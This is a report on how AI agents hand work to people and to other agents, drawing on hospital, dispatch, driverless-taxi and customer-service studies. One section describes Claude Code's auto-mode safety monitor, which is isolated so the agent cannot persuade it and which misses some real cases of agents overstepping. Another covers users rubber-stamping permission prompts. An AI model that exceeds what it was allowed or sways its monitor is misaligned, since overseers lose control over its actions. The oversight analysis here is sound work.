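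Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although that could also be chance. At another hospital, they fell from 54.0 to 29.8. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would be 17 percent instead of 23. The programme probably helped, but 23 percent is a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

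The study by Starmer and colleagues also can't show how much of the benefit came from the five-part structure, because the hospitals introduced it together with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. A hospital that only prints the five headings on a form might get most of the benefit or almost none.

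Later research suggests that the habit can last. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) followed a programme at more than one hospital for 18 months and examined 705 electronic handovers. At the end, eight of nine elements were still notably better than before, but the rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots had not changed significantly. These outcomes depend on much besides handovers, so they are less likely to reveal an effect than a search for individual errors.

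Most of the evidence comes from trainees. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites lasting improvements in a range of settings, but leaves open whether more experienced doctors will keep using the method.

### Mission control, nuclear plants and dispatch rooms

Patterson and colleagues studied handovers outside medicine, at space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They listed 21 handover strategies and went back through notes from 422 hours of observation to see which people used. The handovers typically took between 1 and 15 minutes.

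All the observed handovers took place face to face, so people could ask questions. In 16 shift changes at mission control, they asked 75. Most were requests for an update, more detail or confirmation, but eight tested whether the speaker was right, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Questions like these can help the incoming shift catch a mistake that the previous shift has stopped noticing. If a software agent files a ticket and ends its run, the person taking over can't ask it any.

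Mission control did the most to make handovers reliable. The outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary beforehand, then stayed for an hour to watch the replacement work. Other controllers could listen to many of the updates and correct them. The outgoing controller also explained the team's position on possible changes of plan, so the replacement could defend it if somebody reopened the question. In one case, the team's position was that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the shuttle's return to Earth.

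It was always clear who was in charge. At the nuclear plants, the newcomer took the outgoing person's seat. Ambulance dispatchers also plugged in their own headphones, and one called it "almost insulting" to do so before the outgoing dispatcher had handed over. At all the sites, staff finished short critical tasks before transferring responsibility. At mission control, the outgoing controller once stayed in charge for several more hours because of a fault nobody had fully diagnosed.

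Two of the 21 strategies appeared at no site: having the newcomer repeat the information back, and covering topics in the same order every time. I-PASS requires both. The difference may be due to what the newcomer can see. A dispatcher can look at a map of every ambulance, so the handover only has to cover what is wrong or missing on the map, such as a broken stretcher. Hospital staff have no such overview of their patients, so they have to put more into words.

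Patterson and colleagues recorded what people did, not whether it worked, so the absence of read-back doesn't show that it is useless. The original observers had also been studying other things and may have missed some strategies. HSE recommends a similar mixture for industrial shifts, with a face-to-face conversation supported by written notes and content based on what the incoming staff need to know. It also recommends that they cross-check the information as they take over.

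### Handover notes written by language models

A language model can draft the written part of a handover from a patient's records. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on handovers from the emergency department to wards at a New York hospital. They trained Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on 1,500 cases. Simple rules copied laboratory results, medications and similar data into the note, and the model wrote the history, possible diagnoses and plan. Three emergency doctors then scored the model's notes and doctors' notes for 50 other patients, on a scale from 1 to 5 (best).

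| Measure | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Safety ratings of 2 | 7.3% | 0.7% |

No note, whether written by the model or by a doctor, received a safety rating of 1, which meant a risk to life. The doctors who rated safety assumed that nobody would correct the notes before use, so the scores describe a worst case. Invented facts were rare and posed little or no risk. Missing information and faulty reasoning were more dangerous. The model's notes received a 2 for missing information in 13 of 150 assessments and for faulty reasoning in 11, but doctors' notes never received a 2 for either.

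Automatic scoring gave the opposite result, rating the model's notes well above the doctors'. It rewarded overlap with reference notes edited by the researchers, who had trained the model on similar notes. It also penalised doctors for shorthand that a colleague would understand. A hospital relying on these scores would have chosen the less safe notes.

The three doctors who scored the notes had also helped edit the training data, and the lead author works for a company, Abstractive Health. Both facts would, if anything, favour the model, which makes its lower scores more believable. Those scores don't show how a current model would do. Llama 2 could take in so little text that the researchers had to cut down each patient's records first, which may explain some of the omissions.

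A better model would still omit some things. Hartman and colleagues note that doctors often add things they know that aren't in the records, while the model draws only on the records. Piper Alpha's logs didn't mention the valve, so a summary of them would have left it out. A model that could also search the suspended permits might have found it.

Newer studies have tested discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which ones an AI model had written. The model's summaries were as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the doctors' summaries and 85.3 percent of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright.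 The total quality scores did not differ, so similar averages can hide a few summaries that are unfit for use.

Doctors who edit a model's draft may write better discharge notes than either the doctor or the model would alone. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared 300 notes that doctors wrote unaided with 300 that they wrote with a model's help, all based on the same 50 emergency cases. The assisted notes were more complete, correct, concise and useful, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. But 32 seconds leaves little time to check a draft for omissions, and a doctor taking over an unfamiliar patient at a shift change would be less likely to notice them than one who has just treated the patient.

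## What should an agent's handoff contain?

When an agent fills in an escalation form, it tends to answer the form's questions and add little else. The best evidence comes from ImpasseBench, the benchmark of blocked coding tasks, where Chen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rate 3,149 tickets that agents had written for a person. They gave it the task and the ticket, but not the record of the run or the name of the model that wrote the ticket. It rated 74.1 percent of the tickets sufficient, meaning the recipient could start work at once. For the rest, the recipient would first have to ask about something important.

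| Item | Tickets that covered it fully |
|---|---|
| What is blocked | 99.7% |
| What help the agent needs | 100.0% |
| When work can resume | 99.6% |
| The agent's own progress | 64.3% |

Progress here means the work done, the work left and whether the agent has tested any of it. Of the 815 tickets the judge rated insufficient overall, 793 had incomplete progress information. The gap doesn't always matter, since the judge rated another 332 tickets sufficient despite it.

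The form probably explains much of the pattern, because it had fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted fixes, the requested action and the condition for resuming, but none for work already saved. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for saved changes, unfinished work and test results. An agent that has done nothing should say so too, and the judge accepted "no changes saved" as a complete answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often seems to have left that statement out. When it lost its workspace right after its first successful command, only 23 percent of its tickets were sufficient.

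How often a model escalates is a poor predictor of whether its tickets are sufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra escalated equally often, but 69.0 percent of Gemini's tickets were sufficient, compared with 92.1 percent of Terra's. Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated least, yet 86.9 percent of its tickets were sufficient. Terra's top score may be inflated because Terra was also the judge, although it wasn't told which tickets were its own.

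The ratings also measure only whether a ticket looks complete, not whether its claims are true. Chen and colleagues had the judge check the claims against the record of each run, but left out the results of those checks after finding mistakes in them. Nobody has compared the ratings with human judgement.

### Taking over half-finished work

Someone has to continue the work from a handoff note to find out whether the note helps. Three research groups tested whether notes help in 2026 by giving one agent's unfinished work to another agent, so their results apply to people only by inference.

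In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B while it worked on 75 software bugs. They stopped it after its first edit, after its first test result and, if a test had failed, after its next edit. This gave 181 stopping points. Three models then took over from each point, with the same files but different information about the earlier work. The table gives the share of bugs they fixed and the median number of recorded events (actions and their results) they needed.

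| What the successor received | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46%, 99 events | 43%, 49 events | 34%, 175 events |
| Full record | 53%, 41 events | 49%, 21 events | 49%, 73 events |
| Summary | 51%, 53 events | 44%, 33 events | 44%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 51%, 55 events | 44%, 39 events | 45%, 125 events |

Successors given any account of the earlier work needed 20 to 59 percent fewer events and processed 42 to 63 percent less text in total. The effect on success was smaller. The full record helped all three models, but the summary and the structured notes made a clear difference only for Devstral.

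A summary or full record helped most when the first agent had stopped after a failed test. An edited file shows what the first agent changed, but not which test failure prompted the change. At these 31 stopping points, Devstral fixed 19 percent of the bugs when given only the files and 39 percent when also given a summary or the full record.

At 61 of the stopping points, the bug was already fixed and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral broke it 23 percent of the time when it had only the files, but 2 to 7 percent of the time when it also had some account of the earlier work. Similarly, an accounts clerk who can't tell that an invoice has been paid could pay it again.

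*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of handoff note of equal length: the end of the earlier conversation, copied word for word, and a structured state, in which GPT-4.1 listed the facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. In coding tasks where the first agent had already come across relevant files, the structured state kept 93 percent of their locations, while the end of the conversation kept 13 percent. All six receiving models were better at finding the relevant code with the structured state.

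The researchers also wrote 739 tasks in which the receiver had to respect earlier decisions and completed actions, for example when finishing a customer's order. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52 percent of these tasks with the structured state, 45 percent with the end of the conversation and 43 percent with a prose summary. The structured state had an unfair advantage in some tasks because GPT-4.1 had information about which headings the answer would need, but it also beat the summary in the other tasks.

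These gains depend on the scoring. All six models met every requirement more often with the structured state than with the end of the conversation. When Li and colleagues also checked the order status that the receiver reported, five of the six did worse with the structured state, although only one of those drops was clearly larger than chance would explain. Kimi K2's average score fell even under the original scoring. Notes with fixed headings can also leave out a vital detail. In one of KC and Budathoki's tasks, the structured notes left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests. The successor given those notes failed, while successors given a summary or the full record succeeded.

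A receiver can also ignore a clear note. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the note recorded that the customer's new address was already in the system, but two of the six models entered it again. There were only two repeats in the 114 runs where the note recorded such an update. Entering the address again was harmless, but the same mistake with a payment could send the money twice.

### Why a full transcript is not a handoff

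The full record gave the best results in KC and Budathoki's experiment, but a person would take much longer to read it than the notes. The record added about 80,000 characters to what the successor had to read at the start, while the notes added fewer than 3,000. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need nearly an hour for the record and two minutes for the notes. For the finance manager, that time would cost about £28 for the record and £1 for the notes.

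Anyone reading a transcript has to work out which statements are still true. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 58 percent of Li and colleagues' tasks when it had the full history, and in 85 percent when it had the correct current state instead.

A transcript can also pass on the first agent's mistakes. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through software repairs. The second model always received the edited files, but the researchers varied what else it received. When the stronger model took over, the average success rates and costs per task were as follows.

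| What the stronger model received | Claude Opus 4.7, after Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, after GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Summary by the weaker model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Its own summary of the record | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| *Weaker model working alone* | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
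| *Stronger model working alone* | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |

When Opus took over from Haiku with the full record, it closed less than half of the gap between the two models, and it did better with no record at all. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have fixed 79.2 percent of the bugs at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the discarded work. The record helped when Haiku took over from Opus. Haiku fixed 65.6 percent of bugs with the full record and 60.9 percent with only the files. It seems that a strong successor is misled by a weaker model's mistakes, while a weak one benefits from better reasoning than its own.

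Part of the effect may come from how the researchers presented the record. The model was told that another model had written the material when it received a summary or the files alone, but not when it received the full record. It may therefore have treated the mistakes in the full record as its own. KC and Budathoki told every successor that an earlier agent had done the work and that its notes needed checking, and in their experiment the full record helped. Their successors were also no stronger than the first agent, so the two studies don't really conflict. In any case, it is easy to state in a handoff who wrote the record.

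Summarising the record doesn't necessarily remove its mistakes. Sol made up about 40 percent of the difference whether it used its own summary or Luna's, and 84 percent without a summary. The problem may therefore lie in the material rather than the summariser. If the accounts agent has wrongly concluded that Harlow changed banks, its summary will probably state this as fact, and the finance manager won't know that the only source is the invoice.

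### Keeping facts apart from interpretation

On a set of web research questions, Sol made up 96 percent of the difference when given Luna's full record, although starting again would have been cheaper. The pages Luna had found were presumably still useful, whatever it had concluded from them. A handoff should therefore separate what the agent found from how it interpreted those findings. For example, it should report "The invoice carries a note about a new bank account" separately from the interpretation "Harlow has changed banks", because a manager who reads only the interpretation has no reason to phone and check.

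In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, a program uses the logs to fill in the changed files, the last test command and its result. The model then writes its understanding of the problem, any remaining uncertainties and a suggested next step.

The ImpasseBench experiment with reminders gives some evidence that tickets are more accurate when a program enters the recorded errors and attempted fixes. Each reminder came with a ticket that already contained these entries. Chen and colleagues counted a ticket as passing only if every quoted error and claimed attempt appeared in the record and the agent was right to ask for help. None of the 83 tickets written without reminders passed, compared with 108 of the 217 written with them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the entries from that of the reminder itself.

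Logs are incomplete too, as on Piper Alpha. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) combined logs with a person's account. Thirteen students spent ten minutes playing a game based on hospital errands, then each wrote a note for a successor. A program split the game's log and the student's note into facts, marked the source of each, and kept both versions when they disagreed. A language model then wrote a report from these facts. When the model summarised the log and the note directly, the report contained much more false information and was, by the researchers' estimate, about as useful.

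However, on a measure that gave the harm of false information triple weight, reports based on the log alone did better than those that also used a person's memory. The finished reports didn't label each fact with its source, and nobody tried to continue the game from them, so it remains unclear whether such labels help a reader.

### A template for Harlow's invoice

The failures described so far suggest that a handoff should contain eight items, although no one has tested this exact list. For example, the accounts agent might write to the finance manager: "Payment to Harlow Timber is ready. All checks complete, but it is over my £10,000 limit. Urgent, please approve." The table compares that note with a better one.

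| Item | Poor note | Better note |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay Harlow Timber | Pay Harlow Timber's latest invoice, for £18,400, by Friday, as the clerk asked on Tuesday |
| Current state | Payment is ready | There is a draft transfer with the account number left blank. No money has gone out, and Harlow's record is unchanged |
| What the agent tried | Nothing stated | Searched the emails and supplier records for other news of a change of bank, and found none |
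| What is verified | All checks complete | The invoice matches the order and the delivery note. Not verified: who owns the new account. The only evidence for it is a note on the invoice |
| Why the agent stopped | Over the £10,000 limit | The account differs from the one on record, and the agent can't phone Harlow. The sum is also over its £10,000 limit |
| Request | Please approve | Ring Harlow on the number in its record, not one from the invoice, and ask which account is right. If Harlow confirms an account, enter it and get approval from someone with authority for £18,400 |
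| Deadline and risks | Urgent | Friday. Paying late costs £50, and paying a fraudster could cost £18,400. If nobody has answered by Thursday, the agent will ask the deputy manager |
| Condition for resuming | Nothing stated | The payment system shows the result of the call and the approval. If you pay another way, mark the invoice as paid so that the agent doesn't pay it again |

The poor note is literally true if "all checks" means the checks the agent was able to make, but it could still lead the manager to approve the payment without phoning anyone.

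The better note lists what the agent has not verified, since leaving this out would be as ambiguous as a blank on a hospital's action list. The draft leaves the account number blank, so no money can be sent until someone enters one, which gives some protection if the manager reads only the first line. The agent must be able to see for itself whether the condition for resuming has been met. "Once this is sorted out" would leave it guessing and might lead to the double payment on Friday.

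Software can fill in the sum, the matching documents and the status of the transfer from the company's records, and the agent writes the rest. The note takes about a minute to read. One sentence giving the reason and the request would usually be enough for a question about a £40 invoice, which doesn't need all eight items.

### Checking that the recipient has understood

A complete note doesn't help someone who skims it, so I-PASS has the incoming doctor repeat the main points. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes how current products hand a conversation from an agent to a person. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation and stored details, Intercom's Fin can add a summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. Zhu and colleagues found no sign in the documentation that any of these products checks whether the person has understood.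 Companies that use them may have their own checks.

They propose a "tested handover", in which recipients explain what they are taking on, apply what they have learned and identify what is still unresolved. They also warn that someone can repeat a note correctly without understanding it, and that records of each employee's performance could become intrusive. They have worked through their approach only in hypothetical cases.

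For routine work, a check can be built into the task. Before accepting approval of Harlow's invoice, the payment system could require the manager to enter the name of the person they spoke to and the account that person confirmed. A manager who hasn't phoned can't fill this in honestly, but could tick a box marked "I have read the note" without reading it.

To find out which notes work for people, researchers could give finance staff a series of half-finished invoices with known correct outcomes. Each person would work with one format throughout, such as files only, a full transcript, a summary or the template. Some notes would lack an important fact and others would contain a false one. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) used a similar design to study alerts from an AI assistant. Each of its 114 participants worked with one of two assistants, while the briefing before each scene covered either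 75 or 30 percent of the critical events to come. A test of handoffs should measure:

- how often people make the right decision, counting wrongful payments separately from needless delays
- how long they take, including the time spent reading
- how often they repeat or undo finished work
- how often they notice the missing or false fact
- whether they are more confident when they are right

Many of the invoices should have nothing wrong with them, or the staff will learn to distrust every note. The test would also need about 200 decisions per format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between one format where people decide wrongly 20 percent of the time and another where they do so 10 percent of the time. It would need more if each person made several of the decisions.

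The results would help a company decide how long its notes should be. An extra minute of reading costs the furniture maker 50p. For Harlow's invoice, that minute is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the £18,400 by 0.003 percentage points. For a £40 invoice, it would have to lower the chance of loss by 1.25 points.

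## What happens when agents ask faster than people can answer?

Even a good handoff note can't help until somebody reads it. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, driverless taxis sent so many questions to the same group of people that some taxis blocked the streets while they waited for answers.

### How a driverless taxi asks for help

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff don't drive its taxis or watch them continuously. A car that meets something ambiguous sends a question, an available staff member replies, and the car can use or reject the advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, describes a similar arrangement in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. In its own letters to Markey, Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers.

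Most of these requests resemble clarifying questions, because the car keeps the task and makes the decision. But when a traffic signal has lost power, a Waymo car sometimes asks for confirmation that it is safe to cross and waits until it gets a reply, which is in practice an approval request.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a later recall of more than 4,400 cars, so the fleet has grown since then. The ratio doesn't show how busy the staff are, because that depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help.

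### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that signals began to fail around noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

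Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being stuck. That is about two stops per car, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had causes other than dark traffic signals, such as ordinary congestion, but even if all of them had been at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings there would have involved no long stop. The cars could handle most dark signals alone, but they still made enough requests to overwhelm the staff.

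*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and the dispatcher who phoned Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. So the people trying to clear the stuck cars had to wait in a second queue. The backlog doesn't explain every incident, since firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge.

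Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often.

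At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that Waymo's representatives couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired. KQED later reported that Waymo cars were involved in another traffic breakdown on July 4, though it may have had a different cause.

### Why the requests arrived together

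If a thousand agents each ask one question an hour on average, at unrelated moments, the hourly total will be within about 6 percent of 1,000 in 19 hours out of 20. With 4,000 agents, it will be within about 3 percent of 4,000, so a company with a large fleet seems to need very few spare staff.

But copies of one system have the same gaps, and something that puzzles one of them will probably puzzle the others. If the correlation between any two agents' requests is ρ, the variance of the total is larger by a factor of

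1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of agents. With a correlation of only 0.01, the usual range widens to about 20 percent either side of the average, and it stays there however large the fleet gets. A blackout produces a far higher correlation than that, because every car in the area meets dark signals on the same evening.

Researchers had warned that requests could arrive faster than people can answer them. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) worked out how to staff a remote support centre for driverless vehicles when requests arrive in large batches. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warned that if all US driving were automated, 19,072 remote drivers could face 147,000 requests at once.

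### A thousand agents and twelve people

In a hypothetical case, a thousand agents each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person can answer 120 questions an hour, so 12 people can answer 1,440. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, plans staffing with the standard queueing model, which gives an average wait of 1.4 seconds in this case. If the agents ask 1,400 questions an hour, the average wait rises to 80 seconds, even though that is still within the staff's capacity.

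If requests triple to 3,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,560 an hour. After an hour, a new request waits 65 minutes. Even if requests then return to normal, the staff can cut the backlog by only 440 an hour, so they need another three and a half hours to catch up.

These figures assume that agents go on to other work, and ask further questions, while they wait. If each agent instead has to stop until it gets an answer, the backlog levels off at 520 requests. The other 480 agents then send 1,440 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. More than half the fleet is waiting at any moment, for about 22 minutes at a time.

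The company could respond in several ways.

| Response | Requests per hour | Possible answers per hour | Change in an existing backlog, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1,440 | +1,560 |
| Raise the staff to 25 people | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Have agents ask only about the least certain 40 percent of cases | 1,200 | 1,440 | −240 |
| Settle the 2,000 extra requests with one shared answer | 1,000 | 1,440 | −440 |
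| Answer the 300 most urgent requests first | 3,000 | 1,440 | +1,560, none of it urgent |

Twenty-five people would prevent a backlog but couldn't clear an existing one, and on a normal day they would be busy only a third of the time. Extra staff on call would cost less, if they could start within minutes.

Having agents ask less often works immediately, but the agents then decide 1,800 cases an hour that they would otherwise have sent to a person. If the extra requests are all the same question, a person can avoid this by giving one answer that applies to all of them. Answering 2,000 of them one by one would take almost 17 hours of staff time.

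Triage can prevent the worst harm, though it doesn't reduce the work. The 300 urgent requests need only two and a half hours of staff time in total, shared among 12 people, so a car in front of an ambulance could get an answer almost at once. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor triage may cause even longer delays than a staff shortage would. Some of the stuck cars in San Francisco were blocking others, and answering a car at the back of a line doesn't help until the one in front has moved. A system that treats each request as independent wouldn't account for this.

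### Approving without looking

People can also keep up with a queue by no longer reading the requests. No backlog forms, so this failure is harder to notice.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests they do read some requests.

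Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But even if real users refused several times as often, they would still approve many dangerous commands.

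*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code, found a similar decline over a longer period. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, but that wouldn't easily explain why approval of human-written code fell.

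Hospitals call the equivalent problem alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound many alarms that need no action, and nurses who hear them all day may respond more slowly or turn the volume down. A permission prompt creates a worse incentive, because the agent can't continue until the user responds, and approving is usually the quickest way to get it moving. Many users switch the prompts off. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

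Anthropic addresses this with auto mode, which it made the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A second model checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

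Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

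Where people remain in charge, a company can try to keep them alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving staff between tasks, flagging careless approvals and adding deliberate friction to approvals. These measures all take time. If a careful answer takes 60 seconds instead of 30, the 12 people in the example can answer only 720 questions an hour, which isn't enough even on a normal day. A company that bases its staffing on the 30-second answers of tired reviewers may not notice that it is short of people.

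### Thresholds that move with the queue

The cost rule sets the escalation threshold at 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of a question and c_w the cost of a mistake. When people are busy, a question also delays every request behind it. If that delay costs d, the threshold becomes

1 − (c_l + d)/c_w

If a question causes a loss of 1 unit and a mistake causes a loss of 4, the threshold is 75 percent when nobody is waiting. It falls to 50 percent when d is 1 and to zero when d is 3, at which point the agent stops asking.

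*To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves that the best policy has this form, with a threshold that depends on the length of the queue and the time left. It assumes that the experts are always right. Its method learns how accurate the model is only from the cases it sends to an expert, so an agent that stops asking also stops getting evidence of its mistakes. To counter this, the method assumes the model is less accurate than it seems until there is enough evidence, which makes it ask more often at first. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly values a reviewer's time by the waiting it causes, and *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) allows the penalty for delay to rise faster than the queue grows.

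These models don't specify what an agent should do when no one can answer in time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system gives the model's own answer when the queue is full. *SARC* instead requires the system to treat an action as denied if nobody can respond while the action is still reversible. That rule is much better for a bank transfer, though giving the model's answer may suit a trivia question.

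Denying an action is safe only if the agent can wait safely. Harlow's unpaid invoice can wait in a queue for days, and the worst result is a £50 late fee. A car can't wait safely in an intersection. Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if remote staff don't respond. Waiting also has to be safe when many agents do it at once, since one car parked at the kerb is harmless but several hundred could block a fire route.

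### Does asking less make agents less safe?

A threshold that falls when staff are busy makes agents take more risks in the same conditions that led them to ask. Suppose a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as a question, so the threshold is normally 99.9 percent. If congestion makes a question 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 98 percent, and the agent accepts a 2 percent chance of a mistake instead of 0.1 percent. If a thousand agents each act at that limit, about 20 of them will make a mistake instead of one. The agents' estimates of their own accuracy are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so the real number could be higher.

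On the other hand, asking a person doesn't prevent harm while the question waits in a queue. The cars in San Francisco were cautious at the intersections, but the ambulance still arrived 40 minutes late. People's answers can also be unsafe. The report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

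Marking a region as blacked out seems better than just lowering the threshold, because it gives the cars information they lacked. But that doesn't settle what a car should do at every intersection. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and one of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned intersections with manual traffic control. Nothing suggests that the changes after the blackout caused that problem, but a car that asks less often has to handle such intersections by itself.

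The objection is therefore strongest for mistakes that are serious or hard to reverse, and a company can exempt those from the moving threshold. When the furniture maker's finance manager is busy, the accounts agent can settle more doubts about £40 invoices by itself, but it should still never pay money into a supplier's new bank account without the phone call.

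## What happens when a chatbot passes a customer to a person?

Unlike an unpaid invoice, a customer may become harder to deal with after an agent has failed, because by the time a person takes over, the customer can be angry as well as stuck. The best evidence on such handoffs comes from a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which involved 647 customer-service workers and an agent that talked to customers directly.

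### An agent with a supervisor

In 2024 Taobao had about 38,000 service workers, who worked remotely, were paid per chat and typically had about three chats open at once. Alibaba's agent, built on a language model, could take chats about standard problems, mostly with payments and promotions. These made up only 5.8 percent of chats. The agent followed the same written procedures as the workers.

For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent in the chats it could take and handled all their other chats alone. The remaining 345 workers handled every chat themselves. The researchers also used records from the previous two weeks to compare how each group's results changed. The two periods included 680,676 chats.

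A chat could pass from the agent to the worker supervising it in three ways. One program tracked what the customer was asking for and triggered a handoff when the request went beyond what the agent could solve. Another looked for wording that suggested frustration or doubts about whoever was answering. The worker could also step in before either program reacted. After any handoff, the worker finished the chat. About 65 percent of the agent's chats ended up with a person.

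These handoffs were easier than most because each chat had a worker assigned from the start, so the customer didn't have to join a second queue or start over with someone new. But a worker with two other chats open may not have been following the conversation before the handoff.

### Shorter chats and lower ratings

The random assignment of workers supports the following comparisons. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

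| Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the agent could take | 16.8% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.412 |
| Chats that people always handled | 1.8% shorter | No clear change | Up 0.091 |
| All chats | 3.2% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

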